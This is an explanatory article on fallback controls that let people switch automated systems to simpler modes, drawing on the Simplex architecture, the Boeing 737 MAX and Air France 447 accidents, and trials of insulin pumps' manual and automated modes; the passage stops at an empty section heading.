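# Fallback controls that switch an AI system to a simpler, more predictable mode

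## What a fallback control is

A fallback control is a switch that lets the user or operator of an automated system turn off its more complex part and keep using the rest. For example, a driver can turn off automated steering and steer by hand, and a social network user can turn off the personalised feed and still see posts from friends. In this fallback mode, the system keeps its basic function but runs without its adaptive, personalised or agentic part. An adaptive function changes its behaviour based on data about the user or the situation. A personalised function chooses what to show a person, usually through profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to infer someone's traits or interests. An agentic function takes actions through tools, such as browsing the web or sending messages.

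One example is the *AI Mode Switcher*, a design pattern (a reusable answer to a recurring design problem) from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. A system's architect normally settles in advance which decisions the AI component makes, but a mode switcher leaves that choice to whoever is using the system at the time. CSIRO suggests additions such as a guard that lets the AI component run only under set conditions, and a rollback that returns the system to its state before the AI acted. The known uses are all in driving. Tesla drivers can turn Autopilot features on and off during a trip, safety drivers can override Waymo's software, and the staff member aboard Baidu's autonomous minibus can take manual control by braking.

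CSIRO also lists two drawbacks. Once the AI is off, performance depends on how good the other components are. And if a system works in near real time, a person who keeps switching the AI on and off may disrupt it.

### Stop buttons, privacy settings and automatic degradation

A fallback control differs from a stop button because it keeps the basic part of a function going instead of ending it. CSIRO blurs this difference by comparing its switcher to a kill switch. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, is mostly about stopping and overriding. Paragraph 4(e), as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that overseers can interrupt a system through a "stop" button or similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state. Paragraph 4(d) requires that they can decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or can disregard, override or reverse its output.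 Neither paragraph requires anyone to keep a simpler version of the service running afterwards. The powers belong to the people whom the deploying organisation assigns to oversight, not to its customers, and they cover only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) reports that the EU agreed to postpone the main high-risk duties to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028.

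A system can halt in a safe state only if one is available. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI in robots, describes freezing on the spot as dangerous for a robot that is balancing, a platform carrying a person, or a gripper holding something hot. Such a machine may have to retreat or put its load down before stopping.

A privacy setting can look just like a fallback control in a menu. But if the setting stops a voice assistant from saving recordings and the assistant answers and recommends exactly as before, only what the company stores has changed. The setting may well be worth having, but it protects against a different harm than a fallback control does.

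Graceful degradation means losing functions in planned steps instead of stopping altogether. After a fault, a robot might slow down, shrink its workspace or disable the skills that depend on a broken sensor. The resulting mode can be identical to a fallback mode. But automatic degradation responds to faults that the designers knew how to detect, while a person can switch modes because they distrust an answer or just dislike the feature, even when every internal check passes.

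### The Simplex architecture

The engineering theory behind fallback modes goes back to the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute in the 1990s. They were concerned that people were afraid to change industrial software. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant whose research department had found a way to raise yield and quality. The line manager did not want to use it because the last attempt to change the control code had shut down the process and cost thousands of dollars. Simplex lets new and possibly faulty software run the plant while a simple, trusted controller is ready to take over.

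The trusted controller does not have to match the new one, because a fallback mode can be clearly worse than the full mode and still do its job. Sha and colleagues use the term analytic redundancy for two systems that may produce different outputs but satisfy the same set of requirements. For example, an oxygen mask is a poor replacement for a pressurised cabin, but both keep passengers alive. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes the same point about learned controllers.

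*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a sorting example. Suppose engineers can prove that a slow program sorts correctly but cannot prove the same of a fast one. They let the fast program reorder the list but not add, delete or alter items, and they set a time limit. Then they check whether the result is in order, which takes little work. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list instead, so the output is correct whatever the fast program does.

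Steering an aircraft is harder, because it may be impossible to tell whether a single command is correct. Simplex instead checks whether the simple controller could still stabilise the system after the command. If it could, the command goes ahead, and otherwise the monitor rejects it. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated controller written for that aircraft and a secondary one derived from the control laws of the older 747. Under the sophisticated controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of flight that the secondary one can handle.

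A simple backup can improve reliability more than extra copies of the main controller. The University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a lecture based on Sha's slides, uses the reliability formula R = e^(−kCt/E), where R is the chance of running for time t without failure, C is the software's complexity, E is the effort spent on it and k is a constant. A component that fails on average once in ten years has about a 22% chance of running for fifteen years without failure. Three such components voting by majority have only about a 13% chance, because at least two of them have probably failed by then. Pairing the original component with a backup one-tenth as complex gives about an 89% chance that at least one still works. This calculation generously assumes that the two fail independently and that the switch between them always works.

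Sha requires that faults in the complex part be unable to corrupt the simple part, a condition that matters for any fallback. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how the machine responds, so a backup designed for the intact machine may not work on the damaged one.

### Recoverable states

Switching to the simple controller helps only if the system is still in a recoverable state, meaning one from which the simpler mode can keep it safe. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a rover whose simple controller only brakes. From speed v, with maximum deceleration a, the rover needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, and its state is recoverable if that distance is shorter than the distance to the nearest obstacle. With an illustrative deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the rover needs 10 metres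 to stop from 10 metres per second and 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If a wall stands 30 metres ahead, switching works at the lower speed but comes too late at the higher one, even though the rover has not yet hit anything.

Phan and colleagues define the recoverable region as the largest set of safe states in which every step the simple controller takes leads to another state in the set. A system that starts in this region therefore stays safe for as long as the simple controller runs it.

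Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tried this on a real pendulum that a small neural network kept balanced upright. From the pendulum's angles and speeds, a monitor calculated an index that is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable region. When the index passed 1, a conventional controller took over, and the network regained control only when the index fell below 0.1. After a hard push, the network began to lose the pendulum, and switching to the conventional controller kept it from falling. The wide gap between the thresholds prevents the rapid switching that CSIRO worries about, which can itself make a system unstable. In simulations with the model's parameters varied by 5%, the team found no state that the monitor wrongly counted as recoverable, though they note that such sampling can't guarantee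 there are none.

Designers rarely know the exact recoverable region. If they draw it too large, the system switches too late, and if they draw it too small, the simple controller often interrupts needlessly, wasting the benefit of the complex one. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, try to reduce that waste by keeping several simple controllers available and recalculating the boundary as conditions change. On their path-following robot, the decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average, so the check need not slow the system down.

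In all of these systems, a monitor decides when to switch. With a fallback control, a person decides, usually without any instrument that shows whether the system is in a recoverable state. This hardly matters for a social media feed, because a reader can safely turn off the ranking at any moment, but it matters a great deal for a car at speed. Changeover harm is harm caused by the switch itself, for example when a person takes over unprepared. Sha and colleagues addressed the mechanical version in 1995. A newly started controller can jolt the system it controls, so they ran the new controller alongside the old one, without using its output, until it had settled. A driver who suddenly has to take the wheel has no comparable period to prepare.

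### How much harm a fallback avoids

A simple formula brings these pieces together:

**harm avoided = users in the fallback × (harm rate of the full mode − harm rate of the simpler mode − changeover harm)**

In an invented example, a product has a million users. Over a year, the full mode harms 20 of every 100,000 users, the simpler mode harms 5, and the switch itself harms 1. Moving 100,000 people to the simpler mode therefore prevents 20 − 5 − 1 = 14 cases of harm. If everyone stays in the full mode, there are 200 cases a year.

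Now suppose the company puts the switch in a settings menu and the uptake, meaning the share of users who find and use it, is 1%. Ten thousand people are then in the fallback, and the switch prevents 1.4 of the 200 cases. If the company instead makes the simpler mode the default and 80% of users stay in it, it prevents 112 cases.

Improving the simpler mode prevents much less harm than getting more people to use it. If engineers made the mode completely harmless, the 1% who use it would avoid 1.9 cases instead of 1.4. Doubling uptake to 2% without improving the mode would avoid 2.8. A company can therefore build an excellent fallback and describe it accurately, but almost all of the harm will remain if few people use it.

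The result would also turn negative if the changeover harmed more than 15 in 100,000. Every additional user of the switch would then increase the total harm, and making the switch the default would multiply it. Changeover harm also recurs each time someone switches back and forth. The formula treats all users as average, but their risks probably differ. It understates the benefit if the people most at risk are the ones who switch, and overstates it if mainly cautious people do. "Harm" also has to include whatever people lose when the complex part is off. If the simpler mode misses dangers the full mode would have caught, its harm rate is higher, however predictable it is.

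### What makes a fallback real

The formula assumes that people who choose the fallback get it. A real fallback meets three conditions. First, the named behaviour stops, so a switch labelled "personalisation off" ends the personalisation and doesn't just remove the label announcing it. Second, the basic function continues. If the feed goes blank or the device stops working, the control amounts to a stop button. Third, the choice persists when the user closes the product, moves around in it or updates it. If the full mode returns every time the app restarts, most people will eventually end up back in it without having changed their minds.

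A simpler mode that depends on people also needs funding. Shelby, a computer scientist at Oxford, writes about financial firms that lose an AI system they rely on, and argues that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". Firms routinely name human oversight as their answer to AI failure. In Shelby's view, it counts only if the firm has staff for the manual process who can still do the work without the AI and who practise often enough to keep that ability. Shelby calls the fallback "fictional" where a firm has let its manual process deteriorate.

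One of Shelby's examples is a bank that replaces its rule-based software for monitoring payments with a machine-learning model and then retires the old rules. The bank's plans may still mention a fallback, but it no longer has one. Shelby suggests that the bank consider keeping a maintained set of rules. A decline in the model's accuracy may also go unnoticed, because the model keeps answering on time and there is no obvious moment to switch. Another example is a firm with an AI assistant for customer queries and a staffed contact centre as the fallback. The fallback works at first, but the firm may be tempted to cut the centre's staff as the assistant takes over the calls. A centre with only enough staff for the 1% of customers who ask for a person cannot handle the other 99% when the assistant fails. The examples are made up, so they don't show how common the problem is, but ordinary cost-cutting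 is enough to cause it.

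## Aircraft: switching off automatic trim

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), the automatic system behind two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, was ordinary control software, not machine learning. It moved part of the tail according to fixed rules. But pilots could switch it off in flight, and investigators have studied few off switches in such detail. One crew used the switch and landed, another never used it and crashed, and a third used it but still crashed. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board.

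### Trim, MCAS and the cutout switches

The horizontal stabiliser is the small wing at the tail of an aircraft. Its tilt sets the trim, the direction the nose tends to move when the pilot releases the control column. If the stabiliser is set too far nose-down, the pilot has to keep pulling on the column to fly level.

Pilots of a 737 can move the stabiliser with thumb switches on the control wheel, which run an electric motor, or with a large hand wheel beside each pilot, which moves it through cables. The hand wheel is slow. It takes about 15 turns to move the stabiliser one degree, according to EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the final report of Ethiopia's accident investigators.

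MCAS used the same electric motor. Boeing added it because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled close to a stall, which happens when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. An angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose measures that angle. If the reading was too high while the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS trimmed the nose down. It read only one sensor per flight, alternating between the two, so a single faulty sensor could set it off in normal flight. Pilots could override it with the thumb switches, but if the reading was still high five seconds after they let go, MCAS started again.

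Boeing had already built a more cautious version of MCAS for the Air Force's KC-46 tanker. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, compares the two aircraft. The tanker's MCAS used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and pilots could stop it by pulling back on the column. MCAS as first designed for the MAX could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In December 2015, a Boeing engineer asked whether one failed sensor could cause trouble. In March 2016, a year before the MAX was certified, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and let MCAS act at lower speeds.

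Pulling back on the column also interrupts nose-down electric trim on other 737s. EAIB says Boeing disabled this feature while MCAS was active, because MCAS was supposed to work when a pilot was pulling the nose up too far. MAX pilots therefore lost the most instinctive way to stop unwanted trim. Satcom Guru (2019), a specialist aviation blog, argues that this slowed some pilots' responses.

The 737 MAX had two cutout switches on the console between the pilots. On the previous generation, the 737 NG, one switch cut all electric trim and the other cut only the automatic commands, so a pilot could turn off automatic trim and keep using the thumb switches. *Boeing altered key switches in 737 Max cockpit* (Baker and Gates, 2019) reported that Boeing changed this for the MAX, and EAIB confirms how the new switches worked. Moving either one to "cutout" removed power from the motor, so neither MCAS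 nor the thumb switches could move the stabiliser. The fallback mode therefore left pilots with only the hand wheel, without the thumb switches that were the quickest way to undo what MCAS had done.

A former Boeing engineer told KUOW, a Seattle radio station, that the new wiring took an option away from the Ethiopian pilots. The wiring did remove that option, but Boeing's checklist for the NG already required pilots to move both switches together, which would have disabled the thumb switches too. The old design would have helped only pilots who understood the difference between the switches and were willing to depart from the checklist.

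The switches can also be hard to find in the dark. In *B737 MAX 8 Stab Trim Cutout Switch Lighting Concerns* (2024), a report to ASRS, the US confidential safety reporting system, a MAX captain describes noticing during a night flight that the switches have no backlighting. Pilots can't see them in a dark cockpit unless the overhead light is on, and that light is normally off during critical phases of flight.

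### Lion Air: one crew lands, the next does not

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew flew a MAX from Bali to Jakarta with a newly fitted angle-of-attack sensor that was badly calibrated. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started at take-off and kept going. Once the flaps were up, MCAS began to push the nose down. The pilots countered it with the thumb switches at first, then the captain turned off the trim with the cutout switches. He later turned it back on, but the problem returned almost at once, so he cut it off again. The crew used the hand wheel for the rest of the flight and landed in Jakarta.

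The fallback worked because the pilots had kept correcting the trim before they cut the power, so the aircraft was still recoverable when they did. A third pilot, who was riding in the cockpit, also helped the crew.

The next crew did not benefit from their success, because the captain's entry in the maintenance log left out both the continuous stick shaker and the use of the checklist for a runaway stabiliser (one that keeps moving without a command). According to the summary at the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the Indonesian investigators counted this omission among the causes of the crash that followed, because neither the mechanics nor the next pilots knew what had happened. KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), from Indonesia's transport safety committee, also found that the incomplete entry left the fault unrepaired.

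The same aircraft took off the next morning as Lion Air flight 610, with the same fault. After the pilots raised the flaps, MCAS trimmed the nose down and they trimmed it back up with the thumb switches, as The Seattle Times describes. MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes. For most of that time, the captain undid enough of each movement to keep control, while the first officer searched the handbook for the unreliable-airspeed checklist. The captain then handed over the controls. The first officer's trim inputs were shorter, so the nose-down trim built up until the aircraft dived into the sea, 13 minutes after take-off. All 189 people on board died.

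Neither pilot had touched the cutout switches, which would probably have worked as long as the captain kept the aircraft close to level trim. But in simulator tests that the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites, just two uncorrected MCAS activations made the column too heavy to move.

*Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) summarises the nine contributing factors in the Indonesian report and its conclusion that Boeing's part alone would not have caused the crash. One factor was the crew's trouble with manual flying, checklists and communication, which instructors had already seen in training.

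### Ethiopian Airlines 302: the switch works but the wheel does not

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The times and positions below come from EAIB. The stabiliser scale runs from 0 (fully nose-down) to 17.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Stabiliser position |
|---|---|---|
| 05:38:44 | The left sensor's reading goes wrong just after take-off, and the stick shaker starts | about 5.6 |
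| 05:40:00 | With the flaps up and the autopilot off, MCAS trims nose-down for 9 seconds | 4.6 to 2.1 |
| 05:40:14 | The captain trims nose-up for 2 seconds | 2.3 |
| 05:40:22 | MCAS trims nose-down again, and the captain then trims nose-up for 9 seconds | back to 2.3 |
| 05:40:38 | The crew move the cutout switches at a speed of 332 knots | 2.3 |
| 05:40:43 | MCAS commands more nose-down trim, but the stabiliser does not move | 2.3 |
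| 05:41:49 | The first officer tries to trim by hand and reports that it isn't working | 2.3 |
| 05:43:11 | With the power back on, the crew make two short nose-up inputs | 2.3 |
| 05:43:21 | MCAS trims nose-down for 5 seconds | 2.3 to 1.0 |
| 05:43:44 | The recording ends | |

The cutout switches stopped MCAS, so its command at 05:40:43 did not move the stabiliser. But the crew still needed to trim the aircraft, and the first officer could not move the hand wheel. Returning the stabiliser from 2.3 units to 4.6, its position before MCAS first moved it, would have taken about 35 turns of the wheel.

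Satcom Guru's *Stabilizer trim loads and range* (2019) explains why the wheel was so stiff. When a pilot pulls back on the column to counter nose-down trim, the forces on the tail add up on the screw that moves the stabiliser. To make the wheel easier to turn, the pilots would have had to stop pulling, which would have let the nose drop. Speed also adds to the forces. The engines stayed near take-off power, and the aircraft passed its 340-knot limit 43 seconds after the cutout. By the end of this phase, the crew had been holding the column back with an average force of 94 pounds (about 43 kilograms).

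The pilots probably restored the power because the electric motor was the only remaining way to move the stabiliser. But they pressed the thumb switches only briefly, and five seconds later MCAS acted again. The nose dropped to more than 40 degrees below the horizon, and all 157 people on board died. With the NG's wiring, the pilots could have turned the thumb switches back on while keeping MCAS off.

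Investigators disagree about when the aircraft became unrecoverable. Ethiopia's report blames MCAS alone and concludes that it put the aircraft into an "unrecoverable" dive, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023). The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) holds that the crew could have prevented this. According to AIN (2022), the NTSB believes that enough nose-up trim from the thumb switches would have kept the column forces manageable throughout the flight, even with the stabilizer trim switches in cutout. NTSB (2023) criticised the Ethiopian report for paying too little attention to human performance, and French investigators were also critical. Aviation Week reports that design and certification mistakes have long been accepted as having created the conditions for the crash, but that some people involved in the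 investigation give the pilots' performance even more weight.

The recorded positions support the NTSB on one point. The captain's 9 seconds of nose-up trim stopped MCAS and brought the stabiliser back to 2.3, but it was still far from 4.6 when the crew cut the power. Several more seconds of trimming would have left much less to correct with the hand wheel. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing had issued a bulletin about this problem, and Ethiopian Airlines had added the US regulator's emergency instructions to its flight manual. However, the bulletin mentioned trimming before cutout in a note, as an option and not a required step. Nothing on the switches showed whether it was safe to use them yet. The pilots had to remember to trim before cutting the power while a stall warning shook the column and ground-proximity alerts sounded.

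### Air France 447: the aircraft changes mode by itself

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, was crossing the Atlantic at night from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked its airspeed probes. The speed readings became inconsistent, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls changed from normal law to alternate law. Pilots can still control the aircraft in alternate law, but the computers no longer stop them from stalling it, as they do in normal law.

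This graceful degradation worked as Airbus had designed it, and the A330 was flyable in the simpler mode, unlike the badly trimmed 737. Holding the nose position and engine power steady would have been enough until the speed readings recovered about a minute later. Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, and the crew never recognised the stall even though the warning sounded continuously for almost a minute. The aircraft hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

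The fallback mode was therefore safe for a prepared crew, and most of the danger came from the changeover. The pilots had not chosen to change modes and did not understand what had changed. French investigators found in their 2012 final report that the pilots had no training in flying manually at high altitude or in handling unreliable airspeed there.

Long use of automation can weaken the skills people need in a fallback mode, some more than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Most could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation usually handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. The sample is too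 small to show how common these problems are, but the result fits Air France 447, whose pilots knew how to move the controls but did not work out what the aircraft was doing. Practising hand-flying in calm conditions may therefore prepare pilots poorly for a sudden change of mode.

### Was an existing procedure enough?

Boeing's case for the original design relied on the cutout switches. The company reasoned that a faulty MCAS would look like a runaway stabiliser, which pilots already knew how to handle. It told the House committee that its engineers and test pilots had considered the possibility of a bad sensor triggering MCAS repeatedly, and had decided against a redesign because crews could manage this with familiar techniques and procedures.

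The flight from Bali partly supports this argument. Its crew had never heard of MCAS but still found the right switches. However, Boeing had assumed pilots would respond within about four seconds, and the crew from Bali took far longer. The Ethiopian pilots, who had the warnings issued after Lion Air 610, moved the switches 38 seconds after MCAS first activated.

Boeing had evidence that four seconds was optimistic. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to use the cutout switch and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated this finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that anyone had passed it on to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. The chief engineer of the MAX programme told the committee's staff that he had not known about it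 when he approved MCAS. The committee's staff were critical of Boeing, but they based these points on the company's own documents and interviews with its managers.

Like Boeing, the FAA assumed in its guidance that pilots would recognise and handle a runaway stabiliser quickly. An international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, looked for studies supporting the guidance on reaction times and found none. It noted that pilots in real accidents can take much longer to react than the guidance suggests.

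The tests also left out most of what makes the emergency confusing. A bad angle-of-attack sensor sets off the stick shaker and corrupts the airspeed and altitude displays before MCAS activates. The NTSB found that Boeing had not tested how these alerts together would affect which checklist pilots chose. On Lion Air 610, the first officer was looking for an airspeed checklist while the cutout switches were within reach.

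Pilots also lacked information that would have made the right choice easier. On 30 March 2016, hours after managers approved the more powerful MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to leave the system out of the pilots' manual. He told the agency that it worked only far outside normal flight, and the FAA granted his request. The warning that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed also did not work on most airlines' aircraft, including those of Lion Air and Ethiopian.

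Secrecy explains the first crash better than the second, because the Ethiopian crew had the new instructions and used the switches. Their crash is evidence against Boeing's other claim, that the procedure would still work if pilots started it late. A Boeing engineer had seen this risk in 2016, writing that a pilot who kept fighting MCAS could end up "in a large mistrim", but did not consider it a safety issue.

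### Changes before the MAX flew again

Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide after the second crash. The grounding lasted 20 months, according to Flightradar24. The FAA ended it in the United States in November 2020 on condition that airlines install new software and retrain their pilots.

MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and shuts down for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it cannot trim the nose down further than the pilots can counteract with the column alone. This limit is close to the Simplex rule that the simple controller must still be able to take over. The two flight control computers also check each other's trim commands, and the warning that the sensors disagree works on every MAX. The FAA did not require Boeing to restore the NG's switch functions, so either cutout switch still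 disables the thumb switches along with the automatic trim.

Before the crashes, pilots who already flew the NG could qualify on the MAX with a computer course. The FAA now requires a simulator session in which they see MCAS activate, deal with a runaway stabiliser and trim with the hand wheel. The new checklist tells them to relieve the force on the column with the thumb switches before they cut power to the trim motor. It also says that slowing down makes the wheel easier to turn and that both pilots can turn it together.

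## Insulin pumps: going back to manual dosing

A person with an automated insulin pump can spend months with the automation on or off, whereas a pilot turns off automatic trim for a few minutes in an emergency. Researchers have therefore been able to run randomised trials comparing how people do in each mode of the pump.

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it several times a day or wear a pump. Too little insulin raises blood glucose, which damages the body over the years and can quickly lead to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Too much insulin causes low blood glucose, which doctors call severe when the person needs someone else's help to recover.

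### How the pump sets the dose

In an automated system, a sensor under the skin estimates glucose every few minutes. An algorithm uses the latest readings to predict glucose levels, then increases, reduces or pauses the insulin that the pump delivers. In Insulet's Omnipod 5, the algorithm recalculates the dose every five minutes and aims for a glucose level that the user sets between 110 and 150 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). These details come from the *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, a review of the algorithm by the FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices.

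Most of these systems are hybrids. The algorithm adjusts background (basal) insulin, but the user still has to enter meals. On Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, the first commercial hybrid system, users entered their carbohydrates and a blood glucose reading to get a mealtime dose (Lal, Basina and colleagues, 2019, *One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System*).

In manual mode, the pump delivers basal insulin at rates the user or a clinician programmed in advance, and the user makes all other dosing decisions. The rate at 3 a.m. is the same whether glucose is 60 or 260 mg/dL. FDA (2025), a later clearance of the Omnipod 5 algorithm, describes Manual Mode as operation with the algorithm disabled. Manual mode meets the first two conditions for a real fallback because the automation stops and insulin delivery continues.

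The Omnipod 5 can also leave full automation without user input, a form of graceful degradation. If the algorithm receives no sensor data for 20 minutes, or if a new sensor is still warming up, the system enters "Automated: Limited" and gives no more than the programmed basal rate. Full automation resumes when a valid reading arrives.

An insulin pump's manual mode can still include some automation. In manual mode, the 670G could automatically pause insulin up to 30 minutes before glucose reached a preset low level, according to the review *Current Diabetes Technology*. A user could therefore give up continuous adjustment but keep this protection against low glucose.

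### Trials with and without automation

Trials usually report time in range, the share of the day a person's glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL. They also report HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the previous two to three months. For both measures, the differences below are in percentage points.

The best-known early trial, published in 2019, randomly assigned 168 people aged 14 to 71 to Tandem's Control-IQ system or to a pump and sensor without automated dosing. The second group's equipment was close to what manual mode offers today. At six months, the trial was the longest randomised study of such a system at the time, according to the review *New closed-loop insulin systems*. Time in range rose from 61% to 71% with automation and stayed at 59% without it. After adjustment, the difference was 11 points, or more than two and a half hours a day.

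Two 2025 analyses pooled later trials with earlier ones, and their results are close to those of the 2019 trial. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* combined seven trials of Control-IQ, and *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents* combined trials of several systems in young people.

| Evidence | Compared with | Time in range | Time below 70 mg/dL | HbA1c |
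|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control-IQ trial, 2019 | Pump and sensor without automation | +11 | −0.88 | −0.33 |
| Seven Control-IQ trials | Standard therapy | +11.75 | −0.22 by day (not significant) | −0.38 |
| Trials in children and adolescents | Any insulin regimen | +11.5 | −0.32 | −0.41 |

Most of the benefit of automation comes from less time with high glucose. Time with low glucose also falls, but only by about 13 minutes a day in the 2019 trial. Very young children gain about as much as older people. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* (2026) describes a 13-week trial with 102 children aged two to five, in which automation added about three hours per day in the target glucose range.

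Automation may help most during sleep, when nobody is awake to correct the dose. In the pooled trials of young people, it added 19.7 points at night and 8.5 during the day. The Control-IQ analysis found similar gains day and night, so the difference may depend on the system or the users' age. Where automation does help more at night, a person who wants to dose by hand would lose much less of the benefit by doing so only during the day.

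These trials compare people who start automation with people who don't. *Glycemic Outcomes of Use of CLC Versus PLGS in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown, Beck and Raghinaru, 2020) reports a trial of the opposite change, which is closer to using a fallback control. Researchers randomly assigned 109 people who had used Control-IQ for six months either to keep it (54 people) or to step down to Basal-IQ (55 people), simpler software that runs on the same pump and sensor but only pauses insulin before a predicted low. Over three months, time in range fell from 70% to 60% in the group that stepped down, and from 71% to 68% in the group that stayed. The adjusted difference was 6 percentage points. The trial may understate how much the simpler mode lowers time in range, because everyone in the study had to stop using the device for about a month, and those weeks count in the main result. A fully manual mode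 would probably lower time in range more than Basal-IQ did, since it also lacks the pause before lows.

Going back to injections is a bigger step down. *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes*, a trial published in December 2025, randomly assigned 252 people at 32 centres to six months of either injections or automated delivery with the MiniMed 670G or its successor, the 770G. Among people who started with an HbA1c above 8%, automation lowered it by 0.7 percentage points more than injections did. Among the others, it cut time with glucose below 70 mg/dL by 4.8 percentage points, or more than an hour a day. Some of this advantage may come from the pump and sensor rather than the algorithm, because some people in the injection group had no continuous sensor.

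The gains look even larger in type 2 diabetes, in which the body responds poorly to insulin. In *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes*, Ali, Bilal and colleagues (2026) pooled ten trials with 786 people and found that patients spent 22 percentage points more time in range with automated delivery than with conventional treatment.

There is much less evidence on emergencies. In the 2019 trial, nobody had a severe low in either group, and one person in the automated group developed ketoacidosis. The automated group in the 2025 trial had 1.82 severe lows per 100 patient-years. At that rate, the group's 129 people would have about one severe low in total over six months, so a trial of this size can hardly detect whether automation makes such events rarer.

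The FDA had the same problem with the Omnipod 5. Insulet's main study followed 240 people for three months and had no control group. Compared with the two weeks before they started, time in range rose from 52.5% to 68% in children and from 64.7% to 73.9% in older participants. Participants had three episodes of severe low blood sugar, none of which the investigators attributed to the automation, and one case of ketoacidosis after a suspected failure at the site where insulin enters the body. The FDA cleared the algorithm but judged the study too small to compare rates of severe events, and planned to order another after the product went on sale.

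### Why people left automatic mode

Despite these results, many early users went back to manual mode. Healio's *High discontinuation rate for artificial pancreas among youths with type 1 diabetes* (2020) reports that 30% of the children and young adults in one study gave up the 670G within six months of starting it. Among adults, 33% had stopped after a year, according to the review *Closed-loop systems*. The Endocrine Society's *New hybrid closed loop insulin pump proves hard to use* (2019) reports that nearly a fifth of first-time users at Boston Children's Hospital stopped.

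Others kept the system but used its automatic mode less and less. *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes* (Vijayanand, Stevenson and colleagues, 2022) followed 71 children at one hospital. Six stopped using automatic mode within six months and four more stopped later, while average time in the mode fell from 78% to 63%. *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems*, a review of why people stop, cites a diverse group of adults in which 31% of those who had such a system never turned on the automation.

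These people most often complained about sensor errors, alarms and work, and few seem to have left because they thought manual dosing was safer. Automatic mode on the 670G depended on calibrating the sensor with a fingerstick blood test every 12 hours, plus another whenever the pump prompted for one. A user who slept through a prompt could lose the automation during the night and have another task to do on waking. Alarms, some of them set off by inaccurate sensor readings, also disturbed sleep and social life. Each forced exit from automatic mode gave people a reason to stay in manual mode, which took less work.

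The people who would gain most from automation often used it least. In the review of why people stop, a higher HbA1c at the start predicted lower use of the algorithm, possibly because keeping the system running felt like more work. The harm formula gives a negative result here because manual dosing does worse on average.

Newer systems need less attention, and people seem to stay with them. *Closed-loop systems* describes Medtronic's later 780G as much easier to use. Participants in the Omnipod 5 study spent about 95% of their time in automated mode, though people in trials get more support than most patients. *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology*, an analysis of more than 9,000 people in Tandem's own database, found that users spent a median of 94% of the time in automated mode over a year and that their time in range rose by over 10 percentage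 points. However, it included only people who had used the system for 12 consecutive months, so it can't show how many gave up. In a small 2026 study, *Real‐World Effectiveness and Safety of a Tubeless Automated Insulin Delivery System*, four of 80 children and adolescents went back to injections within six months, mainly because they had trouble accepting the device.

### When the sensor or the pump is wrong

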